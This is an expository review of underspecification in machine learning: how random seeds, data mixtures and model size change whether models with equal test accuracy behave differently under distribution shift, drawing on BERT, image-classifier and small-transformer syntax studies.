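*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* tested whether pretraining adds to the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the 340-million-weight BERT five times on the same text from Wikipedia and books, changing only the seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times, producing 100 models.

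On MNLI, accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 84.4% on held-out pairs from the training genres and from 83.8% to 84.7% on pairs from other genres. The team also tested the models on HANS and on stress tests by Naik and colleagues (2018), some of which add spelling errors or irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true" to MNLI pairs. The models differed far more on most of these tests than on MNLI.

To see whether the pretraining seed mattered, the team calculated an F statistic, which compares the variance between the five pretrained models with the variance among fine-tunings of the same pretrained model. With 20 fine-tunings in each group, the usual form is

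F = 20 × (variance of the five group means) / (average variance within a group).

F is the variance between groups divided by the variance within them, and it should be close to 1 if the pretraining seed has no effect. It was 4.95 for HANS and 25.11 for one of the spelling tests, compared with 1.71 for MNLI pairs from the training genres. The captions of the paper's two tables of F values invert the ratio. The main text defines it correctly, and only that definition fits the conclusion that a large F indicates an effect of pretraining.

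A large F means that a difference is systematic, but the difference can still be small. For MNLI pairs from other genres, F was 20.18 even though all 100 accuracies lay within one percentage point of each other. A standard estimate of the share of total variance that comes from the pretraining seed is (F − 1)/(F + 19), which gives about 16% on HANS and 55% on the spelling test. These figures are rough because there were only five pretraining runs, but they suggest that most of the variation on HANS arose during fine-tuning, the only stage that McCoy and colleagues varied.

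Held-out MNLI accuracy was a poor predictor of which models would do well on the stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues ranked the 100 models by MNLI accuracy and by accuracy on each stress test. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.07 for HANS, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. It was higher for the two spelling tests (0.40 and 0.43) and one test with sentences of mismatched length (0.33). For the other eight tests, it was between −0.07 and 0.18. Since the MNLI scores all fell within a range of one point, the result applies only to models with nearly equal held-out accuracy.

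Models that did well on one stress test did not necessarily do well on another. The correlation between HANS and each of the other tests was between −0.1 and 0.2, and it was only 0.2 for the word overlap tests, which measure a closely related weakness. Some other tests were more strongly correlated. The two versions of the spelling test, one for each set of genres, had a correlation of 0.8, as did the two versions of a test with antonyms. Correlations between the negation and word overlap tests were 0.4 to 0.5. But there was no sign of a seed that did well on the tests in general. A developer who chose the best of the 100 models on HANS would have had little reason to expect it to do well on negation or numbers.

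### Gender and occupation

The same study looked for gender stereotypes in two tasks. The first was the sentence-similarity test with "a doctor is walking" described earlier. If s is the model's similarity score, the gender gap for "doctor" is

s(woman, doctor) − s(man, doctor).

D'Amour and colleagues calculated this gap for many occupations and correlated it with the share of women in each occupation according to US labour statistics. A correlation near zero would mean that a model's gaps did not follow the real share of women. Across the 100 models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On the ordinary test for this task, the models were much closer together, and their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90.

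The second task was pronoun resolution. In a sentence such as "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", the model has to identify "she" as the mechanic. The researchers changed the gender of the pronoun and measured how much the probability of the occupation changed. The models' accuracy on the ordinary test was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between this change in probability and labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In an earlier comparison of different types of pronoun-resolution system, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing only the seeds produced a spread about as wide as changing the type of system.

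All the models relied on gender to some degree, since none had a correlation near zero. The strength of that reliance depended on the seed and had little to do with accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gender correlation was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns, and both intervals included zero. The pretraining seed accounted for about 30% of the variance in the gender correlation for sentence similarity and 26% for pronouns.

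D'Amour and colleagues also examined how 20 fine-tunings of one pretrained model disagreed about sentence similarity. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a set of differences. The largest pattern accounted for 22% of the variation and was related to gender stereotypes, at least at its extremes. Models at one end, but not the other, gave low similarity scores to "man" with "nurse" or "receptionist", and to "woman" with "mechanic" or "carpenter". The team had not set up the analysis to look for gender, which suggests that stereotypes were one of the main ways the runs differed.

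The five pretrained models also differed before any fine-tuning. The researchers tested them on StereoSet, which gives a model a text with a gap and three ways to fill it: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that makes no sense. The combined score is higher for models that avoid nonsense and do not favour the stereotype. The five scores spanned 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020 were closer together, even though they differed in size, design and training data. The five models differed more in how often they chose the stereotype than in how well they avoided nonsense. This fits underspecification, because pretraining directly rewards sensible text but does not determine how a model should treat stereotypes. Five models are too few to show the full range, and scores for single categories such as race or religion are noisier because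 they rest on fewer items.

### Larger models

As of October 2026, no one seems to have repeated these experiments with many seeds on a language model with billions of weights and published the results. Such a study would be expensive, and few developers now fine-tune a separate classifier for a task like MNLI when they can instruct a general model instead. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are similar, but each lacks part of the original design.

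Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has about 60 times as many weights as the smaller BERT, on MNLI and tested it on HANS. They varied the training data rather than the seed, so the experiment does not show how much two seeds would differ. Training the model further after it had seen all the MNLI data hardly changed its MNLI accuracy, but noticeably lowered its HANS accuracy in some settings. When they trained it on artificial data in which every entailed pair followed the lexical overlap heuristic and no other pair did, its accuracy on pairs that break the heuristic dropped towards zero. A model of this size can evidently still adopt the shortcut.

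Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 ordinary benchmark datasets. On a set of yes-or-no questions where accuracy averaged 85%, pairs of runs agreed on 94.8% of the answers, much like BERT on MNLI. On a harder inference task with less training data, accuracy was about 70% and agreement about 72%.

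*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a test in which researchers repeated a fine-tuning run, changing only the seed. On a 1,000-item benchmark, the variation between runs was about twice the error due to the limited number of items. Because the main score itself varied, the runs were not equally good by the developer's own measure, so this is not underspecification in the strict sense.

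Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran the nearest equivalent of the stereotype tests in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three random seeds each and measured 32 biases, including stereotyping and the tendency to judge the same option differently when the wording changes. Bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. When the team swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets, the pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data.

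This result is compatible with the BERT study, but OLMo and T5 differ in design and pretraining text, so the experiment does not show what happens when only the pretraining seed changes. Three seeds are also too few to reveal the extremes that 100 runs produced. To save computing power, the team used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This may produce less variation than full fine-tuning.

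The closest match to the original pattern comes from speech recognition. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) tests language models adapted to transcribe speech and measures their word error rate, roughly the percentage of words a model gets wrong. With six seeds, the rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings like those in the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, which consists of recordings by volunteers. The runs all started from the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Granite-Speech-8B, whose text-generating part is about four times as large, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its three runs differed by 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

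## Does ordinary test accuracy predict accuracy under distribution shift?

The BERT runs had nearly equal held-out scores, and those scores barely predicted which runs would do well on the stress tests. The strongest evidence that ordinary test accuracy does predict accuracy under shift comes from comparisons of many different image classifiers. Those that do better on ordinary test images usually do better on shifted images too, and the relationship is often close to linear.

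### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models. These ranged from old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copy the label of the most similar training image, to large neural networks. The team measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution and on images from another distribution.

Some of the shifts were mild, like CIFAR-10.2, a new test set made by following the original procedure for CIFAR-10. Others came from real applications, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. For each shift, the team fitted a line to the results and calculated R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

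| Training images | Shifted images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | ImageNet-V2, a new test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated images of objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
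| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

Ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift in most of these cases, but accuracy under shift is still lower. A standard network loses 8 to 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, an earlier re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set.

The lines fit best on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. On a line through the origin with slope 0.7, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy gets about 76% on the shifted images, and one with 97.7% gets about 92%.

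Miller and colleagues also varied network size, optimiser settings, training time and the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10.2, each change moved models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99. They conjecture that for shifts of this kind, ordinary training always produces a model whose shifted accuracy is within one percentage point of the line. If so, a developer who wants good performance after the shift should choose the model with the highest ordinary accuracy.

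### Why a straight line can appear

A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each input x is a list of d numbers. Inputs in one class are scattered around the vector μ and inputs in the other around −μ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector u of length 1 predicts the class from the sign of u·x. Its accuracy on the probit scale is u·μ/σ.

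Now the shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes σ to γσ. The classifier's new accuracy is

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + (β/γσ)(u·Δ).

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier, and the second is the classifier's own deviation from that line. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so u·Δ is typically about 1/√d and the deviation is small. In Miller and colleagues' simulation, d was 100,000 and β/γσ was about 16, which gives a typical deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale. For a classifier with a shifted accuracy of 76%, that is about 1.6 percentage points. Classifiers trained on the same examples would have similar deviations, so they would differ from one another by less.

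The argument fails if the shift Δ depends on the classifier. When Miller and colleagues chose Δ to work against one classifier, the linear trend broke down, and that classifier lost the most accuracy. The random-feature theorem of D'Amour and colleagues relies on a shift of this kind. Natural shifts are not chosen to work against any one model, which may be why many preserve the linear trend.

### Shifts that break the trend

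The line also fits poorly if the noise changes in a way that affects some classifiers more than others. Real images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Adding equal random noise in all directions hardly matters to a model that uses the high-variation directions but can ruin one that depends on the low-variation directions. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line's R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

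Their most serious exception is Camelyon17, a dataset of small patches of lymph-node tissue in which a model has to decide whether each patch contains a tumour. The shifted patches come from a hospital that was absent from the training data and has its own staining and imaging. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

Random seeds do not explain most of that range. When the team trained each model ten times and averaged the results, R² was 0.39, almost the same as the 0.40 for single runs. Different architectures and settings evidently led to lasting differences that the ordinary test did not detect. Training on patches with randomly altered colours, to imitate differences in staining, raised R² to 0.77, and averaging over ten seeds then raised it to 0.95. Seeds therefore accounted for much of the variation that remained after training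 with altered colours.

The test set may partly explain this. The new hospital supplied only ten slides, so many patches are alike, and a model that misclassifies one may misclassify hundreds. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in the template sentences of HANS. Miller and colleagues reproduced it by building a test of 10,000 images from altered copies of a few originals, and the line fitted worse when they used fewer originals.

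An ordinary test can also be too easy to separate good models from bad ones. An early version of the wildlife dataset split photographs at random, so pictures from the same burst could appear in both the training and test sets. Fine-tuned models all scored high on the ordinary test, but their accuracy on new cameras varied widely.

### Fifty runs of one image classifier

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* trained fifty ResNet-50 models that differed only in their seeds. It also ran thirty fine-tunings of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, varying the seed and the distribution of the new layer's starting weights. It tested the models on ImageNet images with severe artificial corruption and on ObjectNet, a crowdsourced set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with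 the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied about 22 times as much between ResNet-50 runs on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Ordinary accuracy did not reliably correlate with accuracy on any corrupted set, since every 95% interval for the correlation included zero. Those intervals are wide with only 30 or 50 runs, so a modest correlation remains possible.

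The seed mattered much less on ObjectNet, the more natural shift. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for BiT. This is still more variation than we would expect if errors fell at random among the runs, but choosing the worst ResNet-50 run instead of the best would lose little accuracy. For BiT, ordinary test accuracy partly predicted ObjectNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

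Runs with similar accuracy on ObjectNet labeled many of its images differently. Pairs of ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%. Runs with the same accuracy can disagree because they get different images right or give different wrong labels to the same image.

### Eyes, skin and genes

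The eye-disease classifiers in the same study were ten fine-tuned versions of one network, each with different starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues tested them on images from a camera type that was new to the models and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one. AUC varied more among the ten models on the new camera than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that its smaller size did not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

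Two of the ten models also had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed probability could therefore refer different numbers of people depending on which of the two models it used.

The evidence from skin images is weaker. Some of the skin-type groups were small, so part of the variation between the ten runs could be due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation in four groups with what random grouping would produce and found p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03. Miller and colleagues point out that the lowest value is not corrected for the number of tests. Multiplying it by four, the usual simple correction, gives 0.12, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

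The genetic example uses a polygenic risk score, not a neural network. The score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so several variants can predict a trait almost equally well even if only one of them affects it. Analysts commonly group such variants and keep one from each group.

D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build 1,000 genetic scores for eye pressure. Each score used a different selection of variants from groups that tend to be inherited together. The scores were about equally accurate on held-out British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on participants the study classes as "non-British". The rank correlation between accuracy on the two sets of participants was 0.135, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.20. The standard rule for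 choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on British participants and no better on the others. A likely reason is that a non-causal variant that often accompanies the causal one in one population may do so less often in another.

### How both findings can be true

Ordinary test accuracy can be linearly related to accuracy under distribution shift across thousands of models and still be useless for choosing between two runs of one pipeline. The linear trend covers large differences in model quality, while changing the random seed changes ordinary accuracy only slightly.

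Suppose every model's shifted accuracy is its ordinary accuracy minus 10 points, plus a deviation of its own. The deviations have a standard deviation of 2 points and are unrelated to ordinary accuracy. If ordinary accuracy has a standard deviation of s points within a group of models, then

R² = s² / (s² + 2²).

| Standard deviation of ordinary accuracy, s | R² | Correlation | Chance that the lower scorer of two models s points apart does better after the shift |
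|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02% |
| 1 point | 0.20 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 0.1 points | 0.002 | 0.05 | 49% |

The line and the deviations are the same in every row. A developer who picks a model with 90% ordinary accuracy over one with 80% will almost certainly get the model that is more accurate under shift, but picking a run with 76.0% over one with 75.9% is only slightly better than choosing at random.

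The fifty ResNet-50 runs resemble the bottom row. Their accuracy has a spread of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. For a trend line to explain both, pixelated accuracy would have to rise by about 22 points for every point of ordinary accuracy, going from 0% to 100% while ordinary accuracy rose by less than 5 points. That slope is implausibly steep, so nearly all the variation in pixelated accuracy between runs must come from something that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure.

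Seeds can't matter equally for every shift, though. An R² of 0.997 leaves room for only small deviations, so changing the seed on CIFAR-10 can hardly affect CIFAR-10.2 accuracy much. Miller and colleagues found no clear contradiction between their results and those of D'Amour and colleagues, since both teams saw regular behaviour on some shifts and wide variation on others, but they could not predict which shifts would show which behaviour.

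Many practical choices fall between the extremes in the table. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) examines networks with 88% to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers froze each network, trained a new output layer on images from different classes, and measured accuracy on those classes. Ordinary accuracy and other standard measures predicted this new accuracy only weakly, while some measures of how the networks arranged images internally predicted it better.

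### Groups on which better models do worse

A high correlation over a whole test set can hide groups of examples on which the correlation is negative. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method for finding such groups. For each dataset, the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models that varied in architecture, settings and pretraining. They recorded which shifted examples each model got right, then searched for a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated most negatively with ordinary accuracy. Checking every subset would take too long, so the search gave each example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusted the weights. The researchers then measured the correlation on models not used in the search.

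| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments about different social groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17 tissue, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Camelyon17 tissue, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
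| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs from a new place | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

Across all the chest X-rays, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86. On the selected 55,000 it was −0.60, so the remaining 16,000 or so must have produced the positive trend. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or a widened central chest area.

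Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, and the examples that looked least like the training images usually gave a positive one. The reversal also persisted, though more weakly, when the search used one family of architectures and the test used another.

These checks make it unlikely that the subsets are accidents of the particular models, but they don't rule out wrong labels. A better model is more likely to contradict a wrong label, so a group of mislabelled images would also show a negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues take the near-zero result for the most misclassified examples as evidence against this. But images that only the better models "get wrong" would not be among the most misclassified, so that check is inconclusive. The search also selects examples by how models performed on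 them, so it can reveal a past failure but can't be used to predict how common such patients will be at the next hospital.

In the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes the co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages are the subset sizes in the table. The claim is stronger than the results, because a correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, so the best model on average may be far from the worst on the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues were also more cautious in the published conference abstract, where they wrote that the positive trend "can be" an artefact of combining different examples, than in the preprint, where they wrote that it "is often" one.

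No other group appears to have published a direct reply by October 2026. Salaudeen and colleagues do address the objection that a correlation should not count as spurious if it helps on the whole shifted test set. They answer that a misleading cue can be common in both the training and test data, and so look harmless on average while it harms the people for whom it fails. One of their results fits their account less neatly. Models that link images and text, used without any training on the datasets, showed a positive correlation of 0.62 or more even on the selected subsets. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the models may have seen the public images during pretraining, or may treat both sets as equally unfamiliar.

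A negative trend is a different problem from the variation between seeds. If higher ordinary accuracy goes with lower accuracy on a group of patients, the training data favor models that do worse on that group, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural conflict. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that label errors can contribute, because a model that fits wrong labels has to give weight to irrelevant features, which can cause errors when their values change after a shift. They prove for linear classifiers that enough label noise can cause a large error on shifted data, and find that it can turn the correlation between the two accuracies negative.

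Methods that estimate a model's shifted accuracy without labels also fail when the model relies on misleading cues. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed when groups in the test data differed in a strong misleading correlation. They did not fail when the groups were defined by object class, without such a correlation, and their estimates then had average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 with the models' real accuracy.

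## When the training data fit two rules, what decides which one a run learns?

Real datasets contain so many cues that it is hard to tell why one run relies on a misleading cue and another doesn't. Researchers have therefore trained small language models on artificial English in which two known rules fit every relevant training example. This lets them change one part of the pipeline at a time and count how many runs learn each rule.

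### One task and two rules

In the question-formation task, a model turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, while the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary.

| Use | Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
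| Stress test | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

Both rules give the same answers on the training questions and the ordinary held-out questions, so a model can get a perfect score on them with either. The stress test contains only sentences on which the rules give different answers, so a model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

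The models are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, but they are tiny and trained from scratch. Most have six layers, about 19 million weights and a vocabulary of about 70 words.

Early experiments suggested that transformers strongly tend to learn the linear rule. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) concluded that transformers succeed with syntax because of massive training sets, not their architecture. Murty and colleagues (2023) then kept training transformers long after they had reached perfect accuracy on data like the training set, and found that they switched to the hierarchical rule. They called this delayed change structural grokking.

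The two studies also used different training objectives. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on five tasks. Only language modelling, in which the loss covers every word of the statement and the question, consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Petty and Frank had computed the loss only on the output, which is the question.

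### How other sentences influence the choice

Half of the usual training set consists of statements that the model only has to copy. Copying is compatible with any rule for forming questions, so these statements can include sentences that the two rules would turn into different questions. One example is "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which is centre-embedded, meaning that a clause comes between the subject and its verb. A right-branching sentence has the extra clause at the end, as in the training example with the dogs.

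In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied only the copied statements in the training data and trained 50 models with different seeds on each version. All models reached 100% on the ordinary test. None of the models trained without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule, even when they had right-branching statements to copy. Models that copied only centre-embedded statements strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

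Qin and colleagues attribute this to what a model needs to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, each verb is close to its subject, so the model can rely on neighbouring words. In a centre-embedded sentence, it has to keep track of the main subject while it reads another clause with its own verb. A model that has learned to do this can use the same representation of sentence structure to form questions. The copied sentences therefore affect the choice of rule through the shared weights, although they contain no examples of turning a centre-embedded statement into a question.

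The same team ran a similar experiment on verb tense. When putting "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense, a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gives "smile", and one that makes it agree with the subject gives "smiles". The training sentences again fitted both rules, but the researchers varied the share that were centre-embedded while keeping the total number of sentences fixed. When 5% were centre-embedded, most runs did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences and about as well as chance on centre-embedded ones. At 50%, most runs succeeded on both. Training examples that fit two rules equally well can therefore differ in how strongly they push a model towards one of them.

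The variety of the training examples, as well as their proportion, affects which rule a model learns. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 and changed how many distinct sentence structures they used. With fewer than five structures, models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With between about five and 20, the result was unstable. With 50 or more, models reliably learned the general rule.

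The instability also appeared within single runs. The researchers tested each model every 2,000 training steps and averaged the size of the changes in its stress-test accuracy. When the copied statements came in the usual variety of structures, steady runs ended at either 0% or 100% stress-test accuracy. Others fluctuated throughout training, while their ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Two checkpoints from one such run can score nearly the same on the held-out test but treat new sentences differently, so the stopping point is another arbitrary choice.

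The two rules may compete because a single model can contain a separate subnetwork for each. Ahuja and colleagues found these subnetworks by removing some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much weight each word gives to the others. One subnetwork followed the linear rule and the other followed the hierarchical rule. Both persisted during training, even when the whole model's answers mostly followed one rule. When the researchers added examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, the linear subnetwork disappeared.

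### An average can hide two kinds of run

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 models per condition, each with a different seed, and looked at the distribution of their stress-test scores. They varied the share of copied statements that were centre-embedded. When the share reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80%, but individual runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%.

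The scores also formed two peaks when 90% or all of the copied statements were centre-embedded, so some runs learned the linear rule even from the data most favourable to the hierarchical one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their sentences may have lacked variety, which would fit the earlier result on the number of structures.

Model size changed how scores were distributed. With 90% centre-embedded statements, three-layer models clustered in a single group around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The smaller models seem to lack the capacity to apply either rule consistently. The larger ones usually apply one rule throughout, but which rule varies from model to model.

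This difference can disappear in an average. Let p be the share of runs that learn the hierarchical rule, and let a₁ and a₀ be the average scores of runs that learn it and runs that do not. The overall mean is

mean = p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀.

If runs that learn the rule get every sentence right (a₁ = 100%) and the others get none right (a₀ = 0%), the mean accuracy equals p, the probability that a run learns the rule. A mean of 70% could come from 100 models that each get 70% of the sentences right, or from 70 models that get all of them right and 30 that get none. In the second case, the mean estimates the chance that a new run will learn the rule, but no model has that accuracy. If a change in the data raises p steadily from 20% to 80%, the mean rises steadily too, and it looks as though each model were gradually learning the rule.

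The clearest example of such a smooth average is an addition task in the same study. The researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As model size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the mean rose much more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew gradually. Someone who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

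A strict pass-or-fail score could create two peaks by itself, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' loss, which changes continuously. The two groups remained in both addition and question formation.

They also saw two groups of runs in larger pretrained models. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model with half a billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training it 80 times on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near 0% on the multiple-choice test because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With the same mixture, the version with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored around or above 25%. Seeds can therefore produce separate groups in pretrained models too, but these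 groups differ in whether they learned a skill, not in which of two equally good rules they learned.

### Testing the causes one at a time

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were properly nested. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could check the nesting or just compare the two counts. The stress test used strings such as "())(", which have equal counts but are not properly nested. The models had between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, and all scored at least 99% on ordinary validation strings.

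Some runs learned neither of the rules the researchers had in mind. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training, 18 accepted new strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the others. This rule would have failed on about half the invalid training strings, so the models must have used something better on ordinary data. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. If so, a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs may not reveal, even approximately, the rule it will apply to new ones.

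The table sorts the causes by how researchers have tested them.

| Cause | What the researchers compared | Result | Tested by changing it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Different shares and varieties of centre-embedded sentences | Changes how many runs learn each rule | Yes |
| Model size | One, two or three layers on parentheses; three or six on questions | One-layer models never learned nesting; two-layer models learned it more often than three-layer ones | Yes |
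| Initialisation | Different starting weights with the same data order | Changed stress-test accuracy by over 90 points in some settings | Yes |
| Data order | Different orders with the same starting weights | About as much effect as initialisation | Yes |
| Length of training | Checkpoints of the same run, and longer runs | Can produce a late switch to the hierarchical rule or repeated swings | Partly |
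| Training objective | Loss on every word or only on part of the sequence | Language modelling favours the hierarchical rule | Yes |

The evidence on training length is weaker because it mostly comes from following runs over time. In the question-formation runs of Qin and colleagues, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also fell during training, so later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in more than the number of steps.

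Changing the seed shows that initialisation and data order affect which rule a run learns, but not why particular starting weights lead to one rule rather than the other. Similarly, developers can use the results of the experiments on data and model size to change the odds of each rule, but they can't predict which one the next run will learn.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias, a form of inductive bias, is the tendency of training to find a simple solution when a more complex one fits the data equally well. The network that classified four-tile images from the digit alone is an example.

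If one rule is much simpler for a given network, every seed may lead to it even though the data fit both. This happened in question formation when the training data had no centre-embedded statements: none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule.

Ahuja and colleagues give a more exact account of why the hierarchical rule can be the simpler one. They compare two kinds of grammar that could have generated the training sentences. One builds sentences from nested phrases, and the other builds them word by word from left to right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a grammar G after seeing the data D is

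P(G|D) ∝ P(D|G) × P(G).

A grammar is more probable given the training data if it fits the data better and if it is simpler. A grammar of nested phrases can reuse the same noun phrase rule everywhere, while a left-to-right grammar may need separate rules for each position. Transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule on datasets where the nested grammar was more probable, but not on a dataset where the left-to-right grammar was more probable.

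This supports the idea that transformers tend to learn the simplest explanation of all their training text, including sentences unrelated to the question rule, but the evidence is a correlation across a small number of datasets. The calculation also ranks the two grammars only once for each dataset, so it does not explain why runs with different seeds learn different rules from the same data. Runs may agree when one rule is much simpler and differ when the two are about equally simple, as they may be at intermediate mixtures. Nobody has measured the simplicity of each rule for a trained network precisely enough to test this.

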